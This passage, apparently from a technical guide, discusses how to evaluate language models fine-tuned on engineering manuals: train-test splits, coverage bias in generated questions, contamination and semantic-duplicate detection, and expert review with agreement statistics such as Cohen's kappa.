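If each passage yields five question-answer pairs and a random 20% of all pairs are held out, about 99.8% of test questions will have at least one companion question from the same passage in the training data. The share of test questions whose answers are leaked is smaller, because a companion question does not always reveal the answer.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly when the training pairs contain the answer, and 30% when they do not. If the training pairs contain the answers to four fifths of the test questions, the model scores 78%. If the team instead holds out whole passages, and no other passage repeats their facts, a model trained the same way scores 30%. If the training pairs contain the answers to half of what plant staff ask, the model will answer 60% of their questions correctly. Neither test score gives this figure, because it also depends on the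 share of staff questions that the training pairs answer.

A random split is still a fair test of whether a model can answer new questions about pages it has studied, which is useful for evaluating an assistant for one fixed manual. A low score on held-out passages does not necessarily mean that training went badly, because training on other pages cannot teach a model a fact found only on a held-out page, such as that a particular pump may run for three minutes. The low score shows what to expect when staff ask about a page that the training pairs missed.

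### Holding out passages, documents, plants or dates

A team can make its test harder by holding out units larger than a single question. The choice of unit determines which kind of distribution shift the test measures and which leaks from the training data remain.

| What the team holds out | What is new in the test | Leaks that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | Only the question | Rewordings, and other questions about the same passage |
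| Passages | Facts from pages without training pairs | Facts that the document repeats elsewhere; overlapping passages |
| Documents | A new document, with its own terms and layout | Earlier editions, and text that manuals copy from one another |
| Topics | A new topic | Questions that belong to two topics; background facts in other chapters |
| Plants or equipment types | New equipment, and sometimes new correct answers | Shared designs, suppliers and standards |
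| Dates | Revised rules and changed correct answers | Clauses that the new edition left unchanged; a base model that has already read the new edition |

When a team splits the data matters as much as the unit it splits by. If it assigns source documents to training or testing before it generates and rewords any questions, all rewordings of a question stay in the same set. If it generates everything first and then shuffles, it has to trace each pair back to its source to keep them together. Lee's split of reactor questions took a fifth of the pairs from every document instead of holding out whole documents, which guaranteed that the model had trained on each document in the test.

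Passages are the smallest unit a team can hold out to prevent the leak in the pump example, but manuals repeat information. A pump's minimum flow may appear in the operating procedure, in a table of limits and in the alarm instructions, so holding out the procedure alone would leave the value in the training data. Overlapping passages cause the same problem, because a sentence in the overlap belongs to two passages.

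Separating training and test questions by document or topic is difficult. Two editions of one manual are different files with mostly the same text, so a team has to keep both in the same set. Topics need labels, and many safety questions fit more than one. A question about hydrogen in the containment building after a pump failure could be labeled as either hydrogen or pumps, and that choice affects how much the test differs from the training data.

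Holding out a whole plant from the training data comes closest to installing a model at a new site. The railway study held out projects instead of plants, but deliberately used the same standard throughout, so it tests the model on new projects but not on revised rules. Bolton and colleagues also split long requirements into several shorter questions, and they do not say whether they kept all the questions from one requirement in the same set. Some test questions may therefore have closely resembled questions in the training set.

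A single test project also doesn't show how much results vary between projects. With 13 projects, a team could train 13 times, leaving out a different project each time, and compare the scores, but this would take much more training and assessor time.

A split by date needs separate scores for changed and unchanged clauses. Suppose a team trains a model on one edition of a pump-testing code and tests it on the next. The model should do as well as before on unchanged clauses, but without retrieval it will usually give the old figure for changed ones. How often it does so is the useful result, because staff will meet the same error between a revision and the next round of fine-tuning. A single average would hide this error, since most clauses in a new edition stay the same.

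None of these splits controls for what the base model learned before fine-tuning. Its original training data may have included the held-out textbook. The training pairs and test questions also usually come from the same generator, whichever split is used.

### Which passages become questions

When a generator writes the training questions, those questions determine which parts of a manual the model will practise. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly generators cover a text. They had two sizes of the language model Qwen3 write questions and other requests about a single research paper, a set of long clinical documents and a collection of research papers. A model then marked the sentences that supported each answer.

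About 4,000 requests drew on 93% to 94% of the single paper's text. For the clinical documents, 65,000 requests drew on only 76% to 86% of the text, and for the collection of papers, on 78% to 82%. Most of this coverage came from early requests, and later ones kept reusing the same passages. Within one type of prompt, much of the text was either unused or used many times.

Varying the instructions helped less than one might expect. The researchers used five types of prompt, including ones that asked for factual questions, summaries and practical uses. For each pair of types, they measured how much of the text used by either was used by both. This share was 39% to 46% on the two larger collections and 55% to 68% on the single paper.

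Layout alone can attract questions. Alimaskina and colleagues placed a banner announcing the most important passage above paragraphs that did not stand out. The share of questions about those paragraphs rose from 25.2% to 36.3%, although their text had not changed. In a plant manual, boxed warnings and headings might attract questions in the same way, while an exemption in the middle of a paragraph might get none.

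Stray text from file conversion can have a stronger effect. When the researchers inserted leftover web-page code into the documents, between 53% and 85% of the questions were about the code, averaged over six generators. Assigning each question to a particular sentence reduced this to between 17% and 53%, but a question about one sentence can miss a rule that spans several.

These experiments did not include engineering manuals, and their generators were smaller than the models that generated most of the engineering datasets. The larger Qwen3 model covered somewhat more text but showed the same pattern. The engineering sets are also far smaller than 65,000 requests. The fire-safety set has 25 pairs per chapter, so it must leave out much of a long handbook.

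The held-out questions have the same gaps as the training questions because both come from the same pool. If the generator produces no questions about hydrogen, neither the training set nor the test will contain any.

Instructions to the generator can create gaps too. Aqib and colleagues told theirs to avoid content from tables and figures. Building codes put many of their numerical limits in tables, so neither the training data nor the test covers those limits directly. The fire-safety team asked for answers in the handbook's own words, which favours explanations over calculations and fault diagnosis. Slavchev and colleagues noticed that many of their model's answers had similar lengths and structures, and traced this to the uniform examples in the training data. A test made of the same examples favours answers with that uniformity.

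### Whether generated questions are easier

The generator may write an easy question even for a passage it covers. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compares generated questions with human-written ones on two established reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP tests whether it can reason about quantities. In both, the model reads a passage from Wikipedia and answers a question about it.

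The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions, refining the instructions over several rounds. One researcher then checked larger samples against the original tests' guidelines and found 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. To compare difficulty, they kept only valid questions on which at least two of three people had given the same answer. They tested five models on the human-written and generated versions.

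| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

All five models scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones. On CondaQA their ranking also changed, with GPT-4o last on the human-written version and first on the generated one. Llama 3.3 was an exception on a stricter measure, which required it to answer a question correctly for all four slightly different versions of a passage. It did so for 51.2% of the human-written sets and 36.4% of the generated ones.

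The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The generated CondaQA score is based on 59 questions, so its margin of error is about 10 points, and chance may explain part of the new ranking. The human DROP questions were unusually hard ones that other researchers had chosen to extend with an extra step of reasoning. On 1,000 human questions from the wider DROP test, GPT-4o scored 83.1, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones.

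Reviewers may not notice that a set of questions has become easier. Gill and colleagues asked 16 language-processing researchers to compare human and generated material without telling them which was which. The reviewers often preferred the generated material because it followed the guidelines more closely. The human CondaQA questions averaged 27 words, compared with 18 for the generated ones. An expert who checks only whether each pair is correct, as the fire-safety reviewers did, could approve a set with few difficult questions.

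Filtering may add to the problem. The researchers generated eight questions per passage and kept the first that passed a series of automatic checks. They suspect that such steps made the questions more valid but easier. Engineering teams that discard questions poorly matched to their passage could also lose hard ones, since a question that needs two distant pages will match neither page well.

The five models in this experiment had not trained on the generated questions. A fine-tuned engineering model has, so it has also learned the generator's usual phrasing and answer length. This helps it score higher than its base model for reasons unrelated to engineering, and plant staff will not phrase their questions the way the generator does.

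### What these tests are good for

Held-out generated questions are useful for finding failures. A model that does badly on questions with the same source pages and style as its training data is unlikely to do better on harder ones. In the fire-safety study, a judge model marked answers out of 10. After fine-tuning on the same data, Llama 3.2 3B's marks fell from 3.63 to 1.36, and Llama 3.2 1B's fell from 5.21 to 2.49. BLEU, a text-similarity score, rose for both models, so a team that used only BLEU would have missed the problem.

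These tests also help a team choose between two versions of a model, provided that both trained on the same pairs and so fit the generator's patterns equally well. Wan and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on a better and a worse answer to each question. A judge model preferred the answers from direct preference optimisation in 285 cases and those from ordinary fine-tuning in 192, with 23 ties. McNemar's test gives 18.1 for these counts, far above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

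That result does not establish that the preferred version was more accurate, because the judge also considered clarity, completeness and other qualities. Human experts who scored 100 answers from each version found a much larger difference in fluency (averages of 3.43 and 2.98 out of 5) than in accuracy (4.43 and 4.38).

The other argument for generated tests is their low cost. Gill and colleagues found that generating questions was orders of magnitude cheaper than having people write them, and they recommend it for large sets of "unit tests". In software engineering, a unit test is a small automatic check that one part of a program works correctly, and programmers rerun these checks after every change.

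The same practice suits a plant manual. An engineer can list every safety limit in it, have a generator write several questions about each one, and rerun the whole set whenever the team retrains the model. The engineer supplies the list, so coverage no longer depends on which passages the generator happens to write questions about. A wrong answer shows the team which limit the model got wrong. If every answer is right, the team knows that the model can repeat the listed limits when asked directly, but still has to test it on situations that the manual does not describe.

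## Checks for overlap between training and test questions

Copies of test questions can remain in the training set however a team splits its data. Researchers call this contamination and usually address it by searching the training data for text that resembles each test question. Most searches compare wording, which reliably catches verbatim copies. However, generator models more often produce questions about the same fact with different wording or numbers, which these searches can miss.

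Suppose a test contains the first question below, about the invented pump whose minimum-flow line opens below 12% of design flow, and the training data contain the other two:

- Test question: "An injection pump has a design flow of 400 litres per minute. Below what flow does its minimum-flow line open?" (48 litres per minute)
- Paraphrase: "The design capacity of a pump for injection is 400 litres per minute. How low must its flow fall before the line back to the tank opens?" (48 litres per minute)
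- Changed number: "An injection pump has a design flow of 500 litres per minute. Below what flow does its minimum-flow line open?" (60 litres per minute)

A model that has learned to answer either training question can also answer the test question.

### Searches that compare wording

The simplest check is a normalised exact match. A program converts the training and test questions to lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and looks for identical text. It misses copies with any other change, such as a different word.

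An n-gram check lists every run of n consecutive words in the test question and flags any training text that contains one of them, or more than a set share of them. The most common length is 13 words. The test question above has 21 words, counting "minimum-flow" as two, so it contains nine 13-word runs. The number 400 is the ninth word, so it falls in all nine runs, and changing it to 500 leaves no match. *TinyGSM* (2023), a project that trained small models on generated school mathematics problems, avoided this by removing numbers before the comparison.

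Checking for shorter runs of shared words finds more matches. Among TinyGSM's 11 million generated questions, 22 shared a 13-word run with the test and about 38,000 shared an 8-word run. But an 8-word run can also be a stock phrase, so someone has to decide which matches matter. As another option, *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search that allows a few substituted, inserted or deleted words, and lists 36 examples of benchmark contamination that only this search flagged.

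MinHash estimates how similar two whole texts are, quickly enough to compare millions of them. A program splits each text into overlapping pieces, for example of three words, and treats them as a set. The Jaccard similarity of sets A and B is the number of pieces they share divided by the number of different pieces in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

To avoid comparing full sets, the program uses a hash function to give every piece a fixed but random-looking number, then keeps only the smallest number from each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals J. The program repeats this with 100 hash functions, and the fraction that produce a match is an estimate of J.

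| Check | Paraphrase | Changed number |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised exact match | Missed | Missed |
| Shared 13-word run | Missed | Missed |
| Shared 13-word run, numbers removed | Missed | Found |
| Shared 8-word run | Missed | Found (6 of 14 runs match) |
| MinHash with three-word pieces, flagging J of 0.8 or more | Missed (J = 0.05) | Missed (J = 0.73) |

No check in the table finds the paraphrase, whose longest run of words in common with the test question is "400 litres per minute". MinHash can also miss a verbatim copy of the question in a long training text. In a ten-page document, the copy makes up a tiny share of the pieces, so J stays close to zero.

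These searches are still worth running, because they catch simple mistakes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a logic test that came from the same pool of questions as some of the training data. The team had checked its other sources but not this one, because they assumed it was used only for testing. A later search found that 175 of the 450 test questions shared a 13-word sequence with the training data. Removing those questions changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, depending on the version of the model, so the leak had distorted comparisons between versions as well as individual scores.

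Training and test questions can match because they share source material, even when nobody has copied a question. The cybersecurity project *MiST* (2026) generated training data from public catalogues of software vulnerabilities and attack techniques. Its 13-word filter removed about 3.8% of the training samples, most of them generated from catalogue entries that the test questions also mentioned. Engineering standards can cause similar matches, since training and test questions may cite the same clause.

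An n-gram search can miss reworded test questions. In *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), Vitabile, Ranjan and colleagues describe a science corpus of 159.6 million documents that they built from generated multiple-choice questions. An n-gram tool found 17 contaminated documents, and they concluded that their test scores were trustworthy. The search supports only the narrower conclusion that the corpus contains almost no verbatim test questions. Reworded versions are quite possible, because the team asked its generator for questions in subjects such as college biology and high-school biology, which are also sections of one of the tests.

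### Searches that compare meaning

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists a and b, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The pump paraphrase would probably score high. So would "How much power does an injection pump with a design flow of 400 litres per minute draw?", even though it requires a different fact. Teams therefore use embeddings to shortlist pairs of questions and a judge model to check each pair.

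NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes such a detector. The detector first reduces each training sample to its problem statement and removes recurring template text. It then scores the sample against every test question in two ways, by shared runs of 8 and 13 words and by the cosine similarity of overlapping chunks. The highest-scoring pairs go to a judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, which labels each pair and rates from 0 to 4 how unfair an advantage the sample would give. The team removes samples that have a contaminating label and a rating of at least 3. One such label, "method leakage", covers problems that differ only in surface details or numbers. The changed-number pump question fits this label, but it would stay in the training data if the judge rated the advantage below 3.

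Nobody knows how many leaked questions a real training set contains, so the NVIDIA team tested its detector on simulated leaks. It altered every question from two tests, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), in 13 ways at four strengths. The changes included random typing errors, cropping, paraphrase, translation and abstraction, in which a model restates the problem in more general terms. The team used different models for rewriting and judging so that the judge could not recognise its own output. It then mixed the 14,063 altered questions with 12,763 genuine questions from other tests in the same fields.

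The judge identified 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 79.1% of the altered GPQA questions, and wrongly flagged one genuine question. Searching only for shared runs of words found about a quarter of the altered questions, and comparing only embeddings found about half.

With all the signals combined, the detector found every verbatim copy and 93% to 97% of paraphrases, but only 65% to 74% of abstractions. The NVIDIA team considers these recall figures conservative, because a strongly altered question may no longer be traceable to its original.

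The 13 alterations did not include changed numbers, so the test does not measure recall for the changed-number pump question. The detector did catch some real cases, such as a travel puzzle with 50 metres in place of 500. The judge receives only the highest-ranked candidates for each test question, so if the training data contain very many versions of one question, as generated data can, some may never reach it.

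### Tests of memorisation

A team that fine-tunes someone else's base model usually cannot search that model's original training data, but it can look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) placed other examples from the same dataset before a question and measured how the model's confidence changed. If the model has never seen the dataset, the examples usually raise its confidence. If it trained on the dataset, they may disrupt what it has memorised, and its confidence may fall.

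The method scores a whole dataset, so it cannot identify which pump question leaked. It also detects only traces of the test's own text. A model that trained only on the paraphrase or the changed-number version may be able to answer the test question, but it has no memory of the question's wording for the method to disrupt. A low score therefore suggests that the model did not memorise the test, but is weak evidence that it learned nothing equivalent.

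### Duplicates in a real training set

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues looked directly for equivalent questions in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They define a semantic duplicate as a training item that is worded differently from a test item, but where learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. Soft contamination is the presence of these duplicates in the training data.

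Researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data. They embedded all of the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the much larger original training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test item, they took the training texts with the highest cosine similarity to it and had a judge model decide which were duplicates. The two main tests were MBPP, which contains short programming exercises, and CodeForces, which contains competition programming problems.

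Every MBPP exercise had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. In many of these pairs, the test and training texts look quite different. In one pair, the test problem is to write a program that checks whether two lists share an element, and the training problem is to list all the shared elements. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems were different, but the same algorithm solves both.

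The true numbers are probably higher, partly because the search covered only 1% of the original training data. The judge also missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test item was a special case of the training item, when Spiesberger and colleagues compared it with their own labels on 190 pairs. It counted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates.

They then ran standard decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs. The best method, a search for shared runs of 50 characters, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. A 13-word check removed 6.1% and 0.1%, and MinHash with a 13-word check removed 0.09% of the CodeForces pairs and none of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

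These figures may make the standard methods look somewhat worse than they are, because Olmo's developers had already filtered the data with a 13-word check, which may have removed the duplicates that are easiest to find. The figures also don't show how a detector like NVIDIA's would perform. Spiesberger and colleagues found their duplicates with embeddings and a judge, so they cannot use the same pairs to measure how many duplicates such a method misses. The lower recall of NVIDIA's detector on abstractions suggests that it would miss a substantial share of pairs with different problem statements.

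The search also found that the data for the last stage of training included exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo's developers report a score. The developers have since corrected this mistake.

### What training on duplicates does to a score

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split three tests in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. They call the original items in that half seen and the rest unseen. The first test was the murder mysteries from MuSR, in which a model reads a long story and picks the murderer from two suspects. To make semantic duplicates of these, a model wrote new stories with the same logic leading to the answer. The ZebraLogic duplicates had reworded clues, reordered clues or new categories, such as shapes instead of colours. The MBPP duplicates had reworded tasks and different programs as solutions.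 A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote worked solutions for the puzzles.

Each test also had a control, a test of a related skill from another source. If training on duplicates makes a model better at the skill in general, the control score should rise too. If the score rises only on the original test, including its unseen half, the authors call the result shallow generalization.

| Test and control | Fine-tuned on | Seen half (%) | Unseen half (%) | Control (%) |
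|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR; TrueDetective | Nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| | Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic; ARC-Challenge | Nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
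| | Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP; HumanEval | Nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The effect is clearest on MuSR. Training on 125 mysteries, or on new stories with the same logic, also raised accuracy on the other 125 by about 20 points. An evaluator using a held-out split would have counted all of this as a gain on unseen questions. Texts that were only similar in meaning had almost no effect, so familiarity with the topic does not explain the gain. The worked solutions probably explain part of it, because Olmo 3 reached only 81% to 83% when a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote them.

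Results on the other two tests were less clear. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and the version that combined all three changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that these puzzles, with their worked solutions, differed too much from the originals. About half of the test was already in Olmo's training data, which makes the result harder to interpret.

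Semantic duplicates raised the score on the unseen half of MBPP by 7 points, but each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so some of this may be chance. They also raised the score on the control, HumanEval, by nearly 12 points. HumanEval is another set of programming exercises, so here the model seems to have improved at writing short programs in general.

The controls on which scores stayed flat were poor ones. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so a real improvement in reasoning about mysteries might not have shown up. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions and may have little to do with logic puzzles. The score rose only on HumanEval, which was also the only control that closely resembled its test and on which the model already did reasonably well. The evidence that duplicates can inflate a held-out score is therefore stronger than the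 evidence that the gain does not extend to other benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend using controls that come from the same field as the test and on which the model scores well above chance.

### Gains at realistic rates

A training set made up entirely of duplicates is an extreme case. From the corpus search, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. They applied this rate to MuSR, which had no natural duplicates in the data they searched. They trained one set of models on 10,000 ordinary examples and another on the same examples with 500 replaced by semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries.

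After ten passes through the data, the models that had trained on duplicates did better on the unseen mysteries:

| Model | Without duplicates (%) | With duplicates (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 11.4 |

The Olmo result is the least reliable of these. After five passes, the duplicates had made no difference, and part of the later gap arose because the model without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Both Qwen models already showed a significant gain after five passes.

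Exact copies at the same rate gave Olmo 3 no gain on unseen mysteries (51.2%) but helped the Qwen models about as much as semantic duplicates did. So removing only exact copies could leave most of the inflation.

The rate of duplicates was "realistic" for each test item, but because 125 mysteries had duplicates at once, one kind of puzzle made up 5% of the training set. That is a large share for a general-purpose model, but a fine-tuned engineering model may train only on questions from the same handbook as its test.

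### Several questions from one passage

The experiments used puzzles and programming, so applying their results to engineering questions is an inference. The argument for it is that engineering teams create near-duplicates on purpose. If a team writes five questions per passage and holds out a random 20%, each test question has on average 3.2 companions from the same passage in the training data. In a set the size of Lee's reactor questions, with about 1,040 training pairs, those companions make up 31 in every 10,000 pairs. This is nearly eight times the rate in the MuSR experiment, although not every companion is a semantic duplicate.

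In Ding and colleagues' fire-safety set, the training pairs included an average of 1.7 deliberately reworded versions of each test question, or about 3 in every 10,000 pairs. That is close to the rate that raised MuSR scores by 10 points. But leaving out the rewordings barely changed the team's scores for similarity of wording, so the MuSR gain may not carry over in full.

Murder mysteries also differ from engineering questions in that a model can learn a method for solving them and apply it to a new one. A model cannot work out one pump's minimum flow from another's, so leaked facts in engineering sets should help mainly with questions about the same facts. Familiarity with the generator's phrasing and answer length could help across the whole test.

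An overlap check can flag two questions as duplicates even though their answers differ. Suppose one plant's manual sets the limit at 12% and a second plant's manual sets it at 25%. The questions about the two plants may be identical except for the plant's name. A model trained on the first plant's question may confidently give the wrong limit for the second. Deleting the pair would remove a useful test of whether the model distinguishes between the plants.

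For questions that a team generates itself, keeping records works better than searching text. If the team labels each question-answer pair with its source passage, it can find every training pair that shares a passage with a test question without measuring text similarity. It can also record the fact that each answer depends on, such as "injection pump, minimum flow, 12%", and look for training pairs that contain the same fact. This would catch both the paraphrase and the changed-number version of the pump question.

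Records cannot show what the base model learned earlier. It may have trained on reworded engineering texts as well as the originals, since developers now reword web pages in bulk. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues release 486 billion tokens (pieces of text) that a model produced by rewriting web pages as tutorials, tables, mathematics problems and question-and-answer lists. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), which found test material in a generated programming dataset, recommends fresh questions for one-time use. An engineering team can have staff write such questions after training ends and use them as a control test alongside the generated test.

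### When training on the likely questions is legitimate

A serious objection to treating overlap as a problem is that if users ask mostly predictable questions, a developer can train the model on those questions, and users benefit whether or not the model generalises. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this but reply that developers should then say openly that the test and training data are not independent, and that filling in between known examples, however well a model does it, may not be the same as handling new kinds of question.

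For safety questions, the objection holds when a team can list the questions in advance and each has a settled answer in an approved document. The pump limits and alarm responses of a single plant are likely examples. An operator who needs the minimum flow gains nothing from a model that was never trained on it. Removing training questions because they overlap with the test could make the assistant more dangerous if one of them was the only question-answer pair about stopping the pump within three minutes. The team should instead remove the test question, or keep it as a check of recall and report that score separately.

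The argument also depends on the list staying correct, because a model trained thoroughly on a limit is more likely to repeat it after the limit is revised.

An overlap check based on a list of situations fails for situations that nobody listed. Two faults may occur together, an operator may misread a gauge, or a repair may have left a valve in an unusual position. Some of the most dangerous situations are unlisted, because plants already have written procedures for the emergencies their designers foresaw.

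## Expert review of the questions and grading of the answers

An overlap check can show that a test question is new, but not that its reference answer is right, so engineering teams have experts check the questions and reference answers before a test. Afterwards, the experts grade the model's answers or check the grades that a judge model gave.

### Who checks the questions

For *Nuclear QA*, Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues (2023) had nuclear specialists write 100 questions by hand. The researchers felt that questions a model can extract from a text do not truly test similar models, but they acknowledged that writing thousands by hand would cost too much.

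More recent teams usually have a model write most of the questions. *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) has 1,239 questions based on one nuclear engineering textbook. The 206 numerical questions come from the book's exercises, Llama 3 70B wrote the 283 short-answer questions, and the 750 yes-or-no questions come partly from that model and partly from experts. *IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger generated test covering seven industries. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 generated questions about the maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 generated questions about Hong Kong's fire safety code.

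For *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) had engineers write 150 templates. Each template is a short program that produces many versions of a calculation problem, with a worked solution for each.

| Study | Who wrote the questions | Who checked them | What the reviewers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues | Nuclear specialists | The question writers and the research team | Balance of difficulty and question types |
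| Yuchi and colleagues | Experts, textbook authors and Llama 3 70B | People whose number and background they do not state | Whether a pair was complete and unambiguous |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen-Plus | Industrial researchers and specialists from companies | Whether a question made sense without its source, whether the wrong options were plausible, and whether the reasoning held together |
| Ha and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Two maintenance researchers and two certified mechanics | Whether technicians would ask the question, whether the set followed the instructions, and whether the answer was right |
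| Qiu and colleagues | GPT-5 | Two architects and a fire engineer, two reviewers per question | The question, its answer and its references to the code |
| Gull and colleagues | Engineers | Three experts for each of five branches of engineering | Whether the template was sound, and whether its solution matched their own |

None of these teams tested a model they had fine-tuned on the documents in question, but anyone testing such a model needs the same checks.

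### What review catches and what it misses

Wang and colleagues had Qwen-Plus write four questions about each of 12,151 source texts, for a total of 48,604. A program removed 3,100, for example because a question had the wrong number of options or its answer could not be traced to the source. Reviewers removed another 2,222 and corrected 7,266, leaving a test of 43,282 questions. About a quarter of the generated questions had to be removed or corrected, but this is not the share with wrong answers, because many of the faults concerned format or wording.

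The questions that reviewers removed included 745 that made sense only to someone with the source document. For example, they removed a question about the measured efficiency of a prototype transformer in one paper, but kept one about what a transformer does in a power transmission system.

Some faulty questions remained in the test. One asks which threats to mine safety a particular statistical analysis identified. Fourteen of the 18 models got it wrong, and Wang and colleagues concede that general knowledge of mine safety would hardly supply the answer. Another concerns an infrared peak from the carbon-oxygen bond C=O, which is written as "c=0", apparently with a zero. GPT-5 took this to mean a signal near zero frequency and received 2 points out of 10. Wang and colleagues count this as the model's error, but the way the question was written at least partly caused it.

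A team testing an assistant for one plant needs a different rule about source documents. These reviewers would have had to delete "What is the minimum flow of an injection pump?" because nobody can answer it without the plant's manual, but an operator might ask it. Reviewers of a plant-specific test should keep such questions and check that each one names the plant, the equipment and the edition of the manual.

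Reviewers who read questions one at a time also cannot detect a bias that runs through the whole set. Qwen-Plus wrote the original questions, which might have favored the Qwen models being tested, so Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write 300 more from 100 of the same source texts. Twelve models answered both sets. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.91), where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best and worst models kept their places, but GLM-4.5 rose from eighth to joint third. The team found no sign that Qwen models did better on Qwen's questions. But both generators worked from the same texts and instructions, so the comparison could not reveal a topic missing from both sets.

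Wang and colleagues also checked whether the tested models had memorised the source documents, by searching 188,719 free-text answers for runs of five English words or eight Chinese characters shared with the source passages. On average, 0.09% of the runs in an answer also appeared in its source passage, and only 100 answers reached 10%. This result makes widespread recitation unlikely, but searches for shared wording miss facts learned in other words. Even the reference answers, which Qwen-Plus wrote from the source passages, shared only 9.6% of their runs with those passages.

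### Solving the problem before seeing the answer

A reviewer who sees a question and a plausible answer together may accept the answer too easily. To guard against this, Gull and colleagues had each expert solve one version of every template by hand before seeing the worked solution. Of the 504 results they could compare, 459 were within 1% of the template's value.

The team also tested the reviewers by mixing four deliberately faulty templates into each branch's 30 without telling them which ones were faulty. All three experts in every branch rejected all four. The panels missed none of the 20 different faults, which gives 95% confidence that they catch at least 86% of planted faults like these.

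Judge models were less strict than the experts. A panel of three passed 147 of the 150 templates after revision, but a majority of the experts rejected 15 of those 147 in their first round. The experts took six rounds to approve every template unanimously.

Ha and colleagues give much less detail about the expert review in the Cessna study. They mention several typing errors in the generated questions but do not state how many questions their four reviewers corrected or how often the reviewers agreed.

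### How often reviewers agree

Suppose two engineers check the same 100 generated questions about pumps, and each marks every question as sound or faulty:

| | Engineer B: sound | Engineer B: faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A: sound | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Engineer A: faulty | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 questions. But each of them marks 90% of the questions as sound, so they would often agree even if they marked at random. Both would say "sound" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and "faulty" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), which makes 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

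κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the engineers had each marked half the questions as faulty and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

Kappa is therefore low when nearly everything passes, even if the reviewers are careful. This happened to Gull and colleagues, whose experts approved almost every template. Their verdicts gave a Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two reviewers, of 0.589. Gwet's AC1 was 0.914 for the same verdicts because it assumes less chance agreement when one verdict dominates. For the pump table, AC1 is 0.88. The same review can look mediocre or excellent if a team publishes only one of these numbers, so the team should publish the table as well.

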